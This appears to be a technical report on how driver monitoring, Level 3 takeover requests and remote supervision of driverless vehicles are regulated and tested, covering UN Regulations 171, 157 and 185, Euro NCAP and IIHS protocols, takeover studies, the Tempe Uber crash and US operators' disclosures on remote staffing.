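Torque sensing can miss a driver who has let go of the wheel and warn one who is holding it. Older UN rules required only a check that the driver was holding the wheel, and a system could run for a minute with no hands detected before switching itself off. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, points out that a car travelling at 120 km/h covers two kilometres in that time. In some cars, he adds, an object on the wheel could pass for a hand. False alarms are also common. In a 2024 study led by Alexandra Mueller, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, followed 14 new users of Tesla's Autopilot for a month. About half of the attention warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

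Cameras can do better, but a system that tracks only head position will detect drivers who look away by turning their heads and miss those who mainly move their eyes. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, calls these "owl" and "lizard" movements respectively.

Since July 2026, every new car sold in the EU has needed a distraction warning system, according to Shu's *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (2026). The minimum standard is weak. According to Mütze, the system must normally warn within 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h but may wait six seconds at lower speeds, where pedestrians and cyclists are more likely to be present. It also only has to detect long looks towards the lap or feet, so a driver reading a phone mounted on the dashboard may get no warning. In 2026, the UN forum adopted a regulation based on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs'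 *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

All five signals are physical signs, but paying attention also means noticing a hazard, understanding that it needs a response and being ready to respond. To test attention itself, a tester has to present something that only an attentive driver would deal with, such as a hazard the car does not brake for.

### The warning sequence in UN Regulation 171

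Regulation 171 limits how long a system can wait before giving each warning. The table gives the limits for speeds above 10 km/h in the original version of the regulation, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away.

| Stage | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds, or 10 if the system confirms that the driver is looking at the road | 5 seconds |
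| Escalated request, with sound or vibration | 15 or 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Direct control alert | None required | 13 seconds |
| Response to an unavailable driver | 25 or 30 seconds | 18 seconds |

A hands-on request is a visual signal, and the driver satisfies it by putting their hands on the wheel. An eyes-on request normally adds a sound or vibration, since a driver who is looking elsewhere may not see a symbol, and the driver satisfies it by looking back at the road. A direct control alert is an instruction to steer, or to steer and control the speed, without assistance, and the driver can satisfy it only by doing so.

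If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop itself safely. A system that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane on a motorway, where that is possible and safe. At 130 km/h, a car travels 650 metres in the 18 seconds before it has to begin the manoeuvre.

The manufacturer can start at a later stage, skip stages or give several warnings at once, depending on its safety concept. A tester therefore needs the manufacturer's documented sequence as well as the regulation. The manufacturer also specifies which areas, such as the mirrors, are relevant to the driving task, but the dashboard and instrument panel cannot count when the system assesses the driver's gaze.

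A driver who has looked away can count as visually engaged again after looking at a relevant area for as little as 200 milliseconds, if the manufacturer considers that long enough for the situation. UNECE requires a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods, but it doesn't limit how much of each minute they may spend looking away. A tester should try a series of brief glances back at the road and see whether the warnings become stricter.

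Mütze argues that five seconds is too long for the first eyes-on request, citing a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Five seconds is also longer than the EU's usual limit of 3.5 seconds, even though drivers tend to look away more when using assistance. A two-second limit would produce many more warnings, some for harmless glances, and drivers could learn to ignore them. But that is a poor argument against 3.5 seconds, which carmakers already have to meet for some kinds of distraction.

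The first series of amendments allows a system to skip hands-on requests, as GlobalAutoRegs (2024) reports. A second series, which extends hands-off driving further, went to a vote in June 2026. A tester can check the first two digits of a car's approval number to see which series applies before choosing the time limits.

### How a laboratory checks the monitor

The most detailed public method is Euro NCAP's. Auto Express, a British car magazine, reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts used to earn two points, while driver monitoring has been worth 25 since the start of 2026. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) sets these thresholds:

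- **Long distraction:** one look away from the road lasting three to four seconds.
- **Short distraction:** repeated looks away that add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds, or an alternative measure that the manufacturer proposes.
- **Microsleep and sleep:** eyes closed for one to two seconds, or for at least three.
- **Unresponsive driver:** eyes closed for at least six seconds, or no look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning.

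Phone use earns separate points. The protocol also gives points for detecting drowsiness and impairment from causes such as alcohol.

At least two months before testing, the manufacturer submits a dossier describing how the system works and how often it detects each driver state the manufacturer says it can detect. The system has to work for drivers aged from 16 to 80, from small women to large men, with any skin tone and with narrow or wide eyes. It must also work in daylight and near-darkness, and with clear glasses, beards and face masks. Dark sunglasses, hats, a long fringe or heavy eyelash make-up may stop the system from working, but it then has to alert the driver to this within ten seconds.

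The laboratory checks a sample of these claims on a track, following Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026). Euro NCAP randomly selects at least half of the places the driver will look, excluding those connected with driving, such as the mirrors. The test driver puts on a cap, brimless hat, face mask or dark sunglasses, chosen at random, then drives at 20 to 80 km/h, watching the road for four seconds. The driver then looks at, for example, the passenger footwell until the warning comes or five seconds pass. A camera running at 25 frames a second or more records when the driver's eyes move and when the warning comes. For a long distraction, the warning may miss its required time by up to 0.2 seconds.

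Some tests examine what the car does besides warning the driver to pay attention. The car must brake or give a collision warning at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. To simulate an unresponsive driver, the tester keeps their eyes closed for at least 13 seconds, or looks at their lap for at least 14, and waits for the car to slow down by itself.

A tester can also try to satisfy the monitor without paying attention, for example by hiding part of the face, applying force to the wheel with something other than a hand, or looking up just long enough to reset the timer. Euro NCAP's procedure includes a little of this. If the camera is on the instrument cluster, the driver blocks it with a hand on top of the wheel for at least ten seconds to see whether the system reports the problem. In the short-distraction tests, the driver looks at the road too briefly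 for it to count as a return to driving.

Random selection makes it harder to tune a car for the test, but the method has limits. The laboratory can use a single test driver, so most of the evidence that the system works for other people comes from the manufacturer. One successful trial at each location gives little information about how often the system misses a distracted driver. The "sleeping" driver is awake with closed eyes, while a driver who is really falling asleep may first nod, slump or half-close their eyes.

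The procedure includes a check for false alarms. On public roads, the test driver notes any distraction warning that comes while they are watching the road, and any drowsiness warning that comes while they feel alert. Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw points if such warnings are a serious problem for drivers.

### European and American ratings

Euro NCAP grades assisted driving separately. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) scores how well the car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged, each out of 100, and counts only the lower score. Good assistance therefore cannot make up for poor driver engagement. The protocol then adds up to 100 points for safety backup, which covers blocked sensors, sleeping drivers and collision avoidance. A total of 160 earns the top grade, "Very Good", and 100 earns the lowest, "Entry".

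IIHS published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards in March 2024. The ratings cover only measures against misuse and inattention, not how well the car drives. In some trials, IIHS engineers hid the driver's face from the camera.

| | Euro NCAP | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 5 of the 100 engagement points, and none for torque sensing alone | The system should monitor hands as well as gaze |
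| Eyes | 20 engagement points for responding to long and short distractions and phone use | The system should detect when the driver looks away |
| Ignored warnings | Points for slowing or stopping the car | The car should slow down, notify the manufacturer and lock the driver out for the rest of the drive |
| Restarting after a stop in traffic | More points if the car restarts by itself | The car should not restart by itself after a long stop, or if the driver is looking away |
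| Other safeguards | The system's name and advertising must not suggest that it drives itself | The system should not work with the seat belt undone or emergency braking switched off |

Euro NCAP and IIHS disagree most clearly about whether a car should restart by itself in traffic. Euro NCAP treats restarting as part of good assistance, so it gives three points to a car that moves off by itself and 1.5 if the driver has to act. IIHS sees requiring the driver to act as a useful check that someone is paying attention. IIHS has the better argument on supervision, since a driver may well pick up a phone while the traffic is stationary.

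Euro NCAP also allows a later warning for a long distraction when assistance is on, for example after 4.5 seconds instead of the usual three. The manufacturer must keep the normal timing in at least one situation where attention is critical, such as complex traffic. The delay reduces unnecessary warnings on a quiet motorway, but it lets the driver look away for longer while the car is doing more of the driving. A car can earn four bonus points if it locks the driver out of assistance for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes.

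A car can earn a good overall grade despite poor driver monitoring. Under the protocol, a car that scored nothing for monitoring could still earn 75 engagement points. If it also earned 75 points for assistance and 85 for safety backup, it would be graded "Very Good". Euro NCAP penalizes poor monitoring in the separate star rating, where a car with assistance gets no driver monitoring points unless it earns at least half the monitoring points in the assisted driving test. Anyone using the assisted driving grades as evidence of supervision should therefore ask for the monitoring score.

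In its first ratings, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable (Teammate on the Lexus LS), two marginal, 11 poor and none good. European grades also reward competent steering, braking and collision avoidance, so the much better European results do not show that those systems supervise drivers better. GB News' *The new rules aim to assess how vehicles deal with real-life scenarios* reports that the Porsche Macan scored 85% for assistance competence and 92% for safety backup in a 2025 round, before the current protocol.

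### Drivers who look and still do not act

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested whether drivers who look attentive respond to an obstacle. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automated car did not avoid.

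Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent this. According to the researchers, these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

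A camera would have classed those 21 drivers as visually engaged, and Regulation 171 would have required no eyes-on request. Faster warnings or better gaze tracking would not have helped them. With a sample of 76, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 19% to 39%. People on a test track may also assume that the researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous, which could make them slower to intervene than on a real road. But even a handful of such crashes is enough to show that a driver can watch the road without being ready to brake.

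A test of supervision should include at least one hazard that the car fails to handle, after a long period in which it has handled everything. The tester should record where the driver was looking and when they braked. If the driver looked at the hazard in time but did nothing, the problem is what the driver expected the car to do.

### The safety driver in Tempe

In other crashes, the driver does not look at all. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car testing an automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to supervise the system and intervene if necessary.

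The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it.

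The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road while she was distracted by her phone, as she had been throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers poorly and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

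Uber had a camera that could have shown that its driver was not watching the road, but it rarely reviewed the recordings. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own system for detecting a loss of alertness, but that system was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

A lower warning threshold might have prevented the collision. The driver's last look away lasted about five seconds, so a warning at Regulation 171's limit would have come at about the moment she looked up anyway. A warning at Euro NCAP's threshold of three to four seconds would have come two to three seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h. If the driver had braked firmly 1.5 seconds after the warning, three seconds' notice would have been just enough to stop in time, but with two seconds' notice the car would still have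 hit Herzberg at about 55 km/h.

An earlier warning could have made more difference. The driver looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, which on average matches Euro NCAP's limit of ten seconds in every 30. A monitor that added up this time would probably have warned her, and could have alerted her employer, well before the car reached Herzberg.

### Whether drivers change over weeks of use

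A test lasting an afternoon cannot show how drivers behave once they are used to the system. Mütze cites two American studies from 2021. In one, drivers experienced with driver assistance were almost twice as likely to be distracted with it on as when driving manually. In the other, drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they had used the system.

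In Mueller's study of Autopilot users, 14 drivers covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within a few seconds, and warnings escalated much less often after the first week. But the drivers also did more unrelated things, and looked away more, in the moments around each warning. They seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road and what they had to do to silence the warning, which a test that counted only escalations would treat as improvement.

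The study had only 14 drivers and its system relied on steering torque, so it cannot show how people adapt to a good camera. A camera should be harder to get around, because the driver at least has to look up. But drivers could adapt in the same way under Regulation 171, which requires a lock-out only after the car has had to respond to an unavailable driver more than once. A driver who looks up at every first warning and then returns to a phone may never be locked out. Euro NCAP's bonus for a lock-out after three distractions addresses this habit more directly.

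Regulators have extended hands-off driving without much safety evidence. In January 2026, China's representative asked the UN working party whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier rules before amending them again, and Norway's representative raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the task force's chair replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to fix safety problems. The working party's chair said the group would welcome safety data from any delegation.

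Researchers could get useful data by following the same drivers for several weeks with a camera that is independent of the car's monitor. They would compare how long the drivers look away in the first week and the last, with assistance on and off. They should also give some drivers a different warning strategy, because fewer warnings over time can mean either that drivers are paying more attention or that they have learned when the warnings come.

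## Testing whether a driver can take over in time

A Level 3 fallback user may be reading or watching a film when the car reaches something it cannot handle, such as roadworks. A takeover then runs through six steps:

1. **Request:** the car signals that the person must drive.
2. **Gaze:** the person looks up, often at the dashboard before the road.
3. **Hands and feet:** the person puts down whatever they are holding and reaches for the controls.
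4. **Understanding:** the person works out how fast the car is going, what is around it and why it needs help.
5. **First action:** the person brakes, steers or switches the system off.
6. **Unsettled control:** the person is driving, but steers and watches the traffic less well than usual.

Drivers often take back control before they understand the traffic situation. The German insurers' accident research unit timed distracted drivers in a simulator for *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving* (2016). Among the most distracted, 90% had looked at the road within three to four seconds and had switched the automation off within seven to eight, but it took 12 to 15 seconds before 90% had checked the mirror and the speedometer. Many of them therefore drove for several seconds without knowing their speed or what was behind them.

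The last step, steadying the steering, can take even longer. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to do this.

### Why the first touch is a weak measure

Many experiments report the time from the takeover request to the driver's first touch of the wheel or pedals. This time is easy to record, but a driver can grab the wheel in two seconds and still steer into a car in the next lane.

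A fast response can indicate a poor takeover. In *Take Over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds reacted sooner but generally worse. Ranking warning systems by reaction time alone would therefore have favored the shorter warning.

Better measures follow the driver past the first touch.

| Measure | What it can reveal |
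|---|---|
| Share of drivers who respond too late or not at all | Failures that an average response time leaves out |
| Time to the first action that reduces the danger | Drivers who hold the wheel but do nothing useful |
| Mirror and shoulder checks before a lane change | Drivers who steer without knowing what is beside them |
| Smallest time to collision | How close the driver came to a crash |
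| Hardest braking and sharpest steering | Panic reactions that endanger traffic behind or alongside |
| Lane position and speed over the next minute | Poor control after the driver seems to have taken over |

Time to collision is the time before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 gives some support for using it. The researchers tested warning measures on American driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, time to collision scored 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The records did not come from takeovers, so a laboratory should still check that a short time to collision goes with bad outcomes in its own trials.

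Testers need to set a combined pass mark for these measures before the trial. A laboratory might require that the driver avoids a collision, stays at least 1.5 seconds away from one, checks the mirror before changing lanes and stays in lane for the next minute. A driver who touches the wheel after one second but then drifts across the line would fail.

### What Regulation 157 requires

Regulation 157, the UN rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, sets numerical requirements for the car during a takeover. The table lists the main ones from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) and the warning signals from the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), with a suggested check for each.

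| Stage | Requirement | How a tester can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Request early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds | Ignore the request and measure where the car stops |
| Unplanned event, such as missing lane markings | Request as soon as the system detects the event | Compare the times of detection and request in the car's data |
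| First signal | A visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both | Film the cabin and record the sound |
| Escalation | Stronger warning within 4 seconds, including one the driver can feel unless the car is stationary | Time it from the start of the request |
| No response | Stopping manoeuvre begins no earlier than 10 seconds after the request | Keep ignoring the request |
| The stop | Braking that aims to stay within 4 metres per second squared, with hazard lights on | Measure the deceleration |
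| Severe failure | Stopping manoeuvre may begin at once | Simulate a fault |

Under the rule for planned events, a car travelling at 130 km/h must issue the request at least about 520 metres before the exit, unless it slows down while it waits for the driver. It covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the maximum normal braking. The whole sequence takes about 19 seconds.

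In an unplanned event, the car may reach a hazard before the ten seconds are over. The original version of the regulation, which limited cars to 60 km/h, required sensors to detect road users at least 46 metres ahead. A car at that speed covers 46 metres in 2.8 seconds, so if it first detects a stationary vehicle at that range, it cannot give the driver ten seconds to take over. The regulation deals with this by requiring the system to keep driving after the request and to make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. A tester should therefore put an obstacle in front of the car during the waiting period, while the driver does nothing.

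The regulation also sets no latest time for starting the stopping manoeuvre in most situations. The car must give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts the manoeuvre, but waiting thirty seconds would not break that rule.

The system must also issue a request if the person leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the belt. If the person is in the seat but may be asleep, the system checks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a request. A system that used all the time allowed would begin its stop no sooner than 55 seconds after the person fell asleep, having travelled about two kilometres at 130 km/h. This delay is tolerable only if the car can drive itself for that long.

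When the system requests a takeover, the person can take control by holding the wheel while steering, braking or accelerating, or just by taking hold of the wheel if the system confirms that they are attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead, or looking at the rear-view mirrors, counts as attentive. The regulation requires the request to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but none of its conditions for ending automated control tests whether the person has understood the traffic. The British law commissions were more explicit, and the Scottish Law Commission lists time to gain situational awareness (an understanding of what is going on around the car) among the requirements for a transition demand.

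When the driver takes over, Regulation 157 forbids the car from switching automatically to a Level 2 system that keeps steering. Otherwise, drivers might believe they were in control while a weaker system was steering.

### How authorities check it

To get approval, the manufacturer gives the authority documents explaining its safety case, and the authority verifies them through spot checks, track tests and driving in real traffic. The tests must include a driver overriding the system. The authority also simulates a fault in at least one component and checks the effects, including those on handovers. It does not test several faults at once.

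Almost all of this concerns the car. The regulation mentions "testing with real end users" only as one example of suitable evidence, alongside simulation with real hardware and road tests. An engineer can ignore the takeover request and establish that the warning escalates after four seconds and the stop begins after ten, but that trial provides no evidence on whether a tired commuter would take over well.

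Testers need their own clock and cameras because the car's event recorder is too imprecise to time a takeover. Under the original text, it records the times of requests and takeovers to the nearest second, accurate to within one second either way. The interval between two records could therefore be wrong by two seconds or more, which is at least half the four-second limit for escalation.

### What Regulation 185 asks for

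Regulation 185 relies on the manufacturer's safety case instead of fixed tests. Paragraph 7.3.2.14 requires "sufficient" tests of the fallback response, so what testing it requires depends on what counts as sufficient.

In April 2026, the European Commission proposed dropping user numbers and statistical methods from the guidance on this paragraph. According to GlobalAutoRegs, "sufficient" would refer to the scope of the tests, and the guidance would encourage manufacturers to explain how they chose their scenarios and justify the total number.

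GlobalAutoRegs reports that a companion proposal on paragraph 8.3.2.4.1.4 contains the encouragement to justify participant numbers by calculation, so the deletion matters less than it seems. But that text belongs to a different clause, so a manufacturer could meet the explanation of "sufficient" with many scenarios and very few people in each.

Suppose a study tests five people in each of 12 scenarios, and all 60 trials end in a safe takeover. The study covers a wide range of situations, but five successes out of five in any one scenario are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. Pooling the 60 trials lowers the upper bound to about 5%, but only if the scenarios are equally difficult and each trial uses a different person. Scenarios such as sudden fog and a planned motorway exit probably differ in difficulty.

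The Commission's wording is still a proposal. The working party submitted its guidance document to the UN vehicle forum on 13 November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and an assessor should check the explanation of paragraph 7.3.2.14 in the final version before relying on the April text. Either way, the assessor has to settle several things with the manufacturer:

- what counts as a failed takeover, including a late, absent or dangerous one;
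- the highest failure rate that the safety case can tolerate;
- how many people that rate requires in the hardest scenarios;
- who they are, and what they were doing when the request came.

If the safety case assumes that 95% of users take over safely, a test of about 60 different people with no failures would support that assumption. A test of 20 people with no failures would be too small, because the failure rate could still be around 14%.

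Disputes over a failed test could also favour the manufacturer by chance. Under another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor whose confirmatory test shows an apparent breach passes the results to the manufacturer, which repeats the test. If the results agree, the manufacturer develops a remedy; if they differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This is sensible for a sensor that either detects an obstacle or does not, but tests with people can give different results even when nothing has changed. If one user in ten fails, a second trial with ten users has a 35% chance of showing no failures. The assessor should therefore combine the results of both trials.

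The handover changes that Canada and its partners proposed in October 2026 may help somewhat. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car would skip the handover and go straight to a safe stop if too little time remained. It would also have to escalate its warnings if the user was not re-engaging, and tell the user promptly if it had called off the handover. The drafting group plans to have proposals for amendments on user interaction ready by the end of October 2027 and final texts a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary.

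### What the experiments found

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long people take to resume control when nothing is forcing them to hurry. Their 26 participants travelled at 70 miles per hour on a simulated motorway, sometimes watching the road and sometimes reading. When the car prompted them to take over, the median time was about 4.6 seconds if they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. Individual times ranged from about two seconds to almost 26.

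The range of times is more useful than the average. The average driver would have been ready well within Regulation 157's ten seconds, but a car takes about 19 seconds to stop from 130 km/h, and the slowest driver would still have been getting ready after that. This suggests that a car should start unhurried handovers well before ten seconds are left. It does not show that the slow drivers would have missed an urgent request, because they had no reason to rush and no escalating alarm.

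*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Their average takeover times ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, with a mean of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the takeover request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Holding a device or doing a task that occupied their eyes slowed them down.

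The 2.7-second figure mixes emergencies with calm handovers and measures how soon drivers responded, not how well they then drove, so it does not show how long drivers need. Zhang and colleagues also found that response times varied more where the average was longer. A change that adds a second to the average, such as letting drivers hold a phone, is therefore likely to add more than a second for the slowest drivers.

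Long automated drives add the problem of fatigue. In *Asleep at the Automated Wheel* (2019), Vogelpohl and colleagues put 60 people in a simulator for up to an hour, some with automation and some driving manually. Some were short of sleep when they arrived, while others were tired only by the monotony of the drive. The people with automation showed facial signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes, and several closed their eyes for long periods. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and it took them about 40 minutes.

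When asked to take over, the sleep-deprived users of automation took 3.2 seconds on average to switch it off, against 2.4 seconds for those tired only by the drive. The averages differed little, but the standard deviation was 2.1 seconds against 0.9, because a minority of the sleep-deprived drivers were much slower. A trial that recruits rested volunteers and ends after ten minutes would miss these drivers. The researchers also suggest that a moderate distraction might keep users alert. This complicates a simple ban on phones and films, because an activity that delays a driver by a second may also keep that driver awake.

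There is less evidence from real roads. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) studied 30 people on public roads. A hidden driver controlled the car, so the participants could behave as if it drove itself. After a request, they tended to look at the instrument cluster before the road, and their attention to the road ahead took more than 15 seconds to return to its level in manual driving. By then, a Regulation 157 car whose driver had not responded could have been braking for five seconds. A driver who had responded might have been in charge for more than five seconds while still looking around less than usual. This is the best reason to keep recording after the takeover.

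### What simulators distort

Exposing a sleepy driver to a real collision would be unethical, so most takeover research takes place in simulators. Simulator results overstate how well drivers take over in some respects and understate it in others.

As on a test track, participants may be slower because they feel safe, or faster because they expect something to happen. Repeated takeovers in one session also give them practice, which Zhang and colleagues found makes people faster. Each participant's first takeover is therefore more informative than the later ones, and a laboratory should report it separately.

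A fixed simulator also does not press the driver into the belt when the car brakes, and a projected image can make distance and speed harder to judge. Hallvig and colleagues, in *Sleepy Driving on the Real Road and in the Simulator* (2013), found that the same drivers were sleepier in the simulator than on the real road. The fatigue that Vogelpohl and colleagues found after 15 to 35 minutes may therefore take longer to appear on a real motorway.

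In *Transition to Manual: Comparing Simulator with On-Road Control Transitions* (2017), Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people using a Tesla with Autopilot on a public motorway. The road drivers generally resumed control faster, although the patterns in the two groups were strongly correlated. But Autopilot is a Level 2 system whose driver has to watch the road, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the simulator from the effect of supervising.

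Simulators are good for comparing designs, such as a vibrating seat and a chime, but their results are poor evidence for an absolute claim, such as that 95% of users will take over within ten seconds. To support such a claim, the manufacturer needs at least some trials on a track or a real road, starting with calm handovers, to measure how far off its simulator times are.

### Whether to abandon the fallback role

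Some developers concluded years ago that cars should not rely on a driver to take over. In 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told reporters that the company had dropped a feature that did. Cameras had shown employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at motorway speeds while testing it. Krafcik called the results "pretty scary" and said that people who had lost track of their surroundings found it hard to take over.

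The argument applies even to careful users, because a Level 3 system lets them stop following the traffic and then, at an unpredictable moment, requires them to take over as if they had been following it. Better warnings make drivers look up sooner but cannot show them what the traffic did in the previous minute. On this view, the car should either keep the driver involved throughout or never need a driver.

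Manufacturers reply that safety does not depend on the user, because the car can stop itself. Mercedes-Benz says that if the driver ignores increasingly urgent prompts, its Drive Pilot system brakes to a standstill with the hazard lights on, then calls for help and unlocks the doors. Regulation 157 requires the stop. Afterwards the system stays unavailable until the next engine start, which gives users some reason not to ignore requests to take over.

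The reply covers the sleeping user, who does nothing, and calm handovers before a planned exit, which it makes fairly safe. It does not cover two other cases well. The first is a severe failure, after which Regulation 157 accepts that the system may no longer be able to meet its requirements, and a car that cannot change lanes may have to stop in live traffic. The second, which is probably more common, is the user who responds badly. Someone who wakes with a start, seizes the wheel and swerves has switched off the stop function that would have protected them if they had done nothing.

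The proposal by Canada and its partners to let the car take control back during an unsafe handover is aimed at this user. It deserves support, though the car could resist a driver who is right. Until something like it is in force, the fallback role is easiest to defend for planned handovers with plenty of time. If a manufacturer's safety case relies on the user to take over and avoid a sudden hazard, the takeover trials have to show that users can do so, and an assessor should expect many more than twenty people in them. If the safety case does not rely on this, the manufacturer should be able to show that the car reaches a safe stop in every scenario with the user asleep, and that a startled user cannot easily make things worse.

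## Testing remote supervision of driverless vehicles

A Level 4 vehicle does not rely on a user to take over, but every major American operator still staffs remote control rooms. When a robotaxi meets a blocked street or an unfamiliar signal, it can request help over a mobile network. The person who answers has usually not been following the journey and sees the scene only through the vehicle's sensors. Testers therefore have to check the network connection and control-room staffing as well as the person responding.

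### Driving, assisting and monitoring from a distance

*Order to Adopt*, the testing rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles finalised in April 2026, has separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. Control rooms also monitor their fleets. Remote driving, remote assistance and fleet monitoring can each fail in different ways.

| Task | What the person does | What failure looks like |
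|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The vehicle hits something because a picture or command arrived late, or the link drops while it is moving |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question, or approves or suggests a path | The vehicle follows wrong advice, or blocks the road while it waits |
| Fleet monitoring | Watches vehicles, connections and workload | Nobody notices a stranded vehicle, or that many vehicles are stopping for the same reason |

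Remote staff at some companies can both advise a vehicle and control its movement. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of seven company letters to Senator Edward Markey, states that Aurora's driverless lorries accept only information and advice. Tesla's staff mostly advise too, but as a last resort they can take control of a robotaxi that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's letter rules out remote driving, yet describes a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training. A tester should treat such a tool as remote driving, whatever the company calls it, because a person chooses when and in what direction the car moves.

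### What the rules require

California sets stricter requirements for remote drivers than for remote assistants. A remote driver needs a state permit, three years with a valid licence, and no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs a valid licence, but the rule does not specify the issuing country. Both must be trained and certified for each type of task they handle, and be able to immobilise the vehicle.

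The rules set no maximum number of vehicles per assistant, but the company must describe how it decides how many assistants to have available. Its safety case must give the average and maximum delay on the link, with evidence that operations are robust at those delays, but the rules set no limit on the delay. The company must also monitor the link continuously, over a redundant network, and explain what the vehicle does if the link fails.

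The emergency requirements are easier to test. Since July 2026, companies applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit for lighter vehicles have had to certify that staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. When officials declare an area off limits, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. An auditor can call the line at random hours and ask which lane the vehicle is in. The company would fail the test if the person who answered didn't know, even if they answered within 30 seconds.

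Germany's Road Traffic Act assigns remote supervision to a "technical supervisor", who does not have to watch the vehicle constantly but must be able to switch off its autonomous function and approve manoeuvres that it proposes when it is stuck. If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal-risk state. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, defined this state as a standstill in the safest possible place, triggered by either the vehicle or the supervisor.

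A 2021 draft of the ordinance that implements the Act required the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification. Bitkom (2021), the German digital industry association, replied that large fleets need to divide the work among people qualified for particular tasks. This objection is reasonable, because an engineering degree is poor evidence that someone can judge a traffic scene on a screen. California's certification by task is closer to what a tester would want to measure. According to Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the supervisor must still be a natural person, and the industry wants companies to be allowed to fill the role. Keeping a named person makes clear who had to act, but that person may have no control over how many colleagues are on shift.

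Germany regulates remote driving separately and requires the remote driver and the equipment to be physically in the country.

UN Regulation 185 adds little on remote supervision for now because its drafters deferred remote assistance. The vehicle must still reach a safe stop, so an assessor can test what happens when remote help does not arrive.

### What the operators have disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help, how long the communication delay is and how many people they employ. The table combines information from their letters with figures from his office's report on the inquiry, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Delays are one-way and in milliseconds.

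| Company | Delay on the link | Staffing and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | 100–140, and 500 at worst | Shifts of 7¾ hours, with a 10-minute break every 75 minutes |
| Motional | 300 to the person, 80 back to the vehicle | One centre, in Las Vegas |
| Nuro | 200 | Centres in the United States |
| Tesla | Not given | Typically 7½ hours of active work per shift |
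| Waymo | Median of 150 from US centres and 250 from abroad | About 70 agents on duty, for more than 3,000 vehicles |
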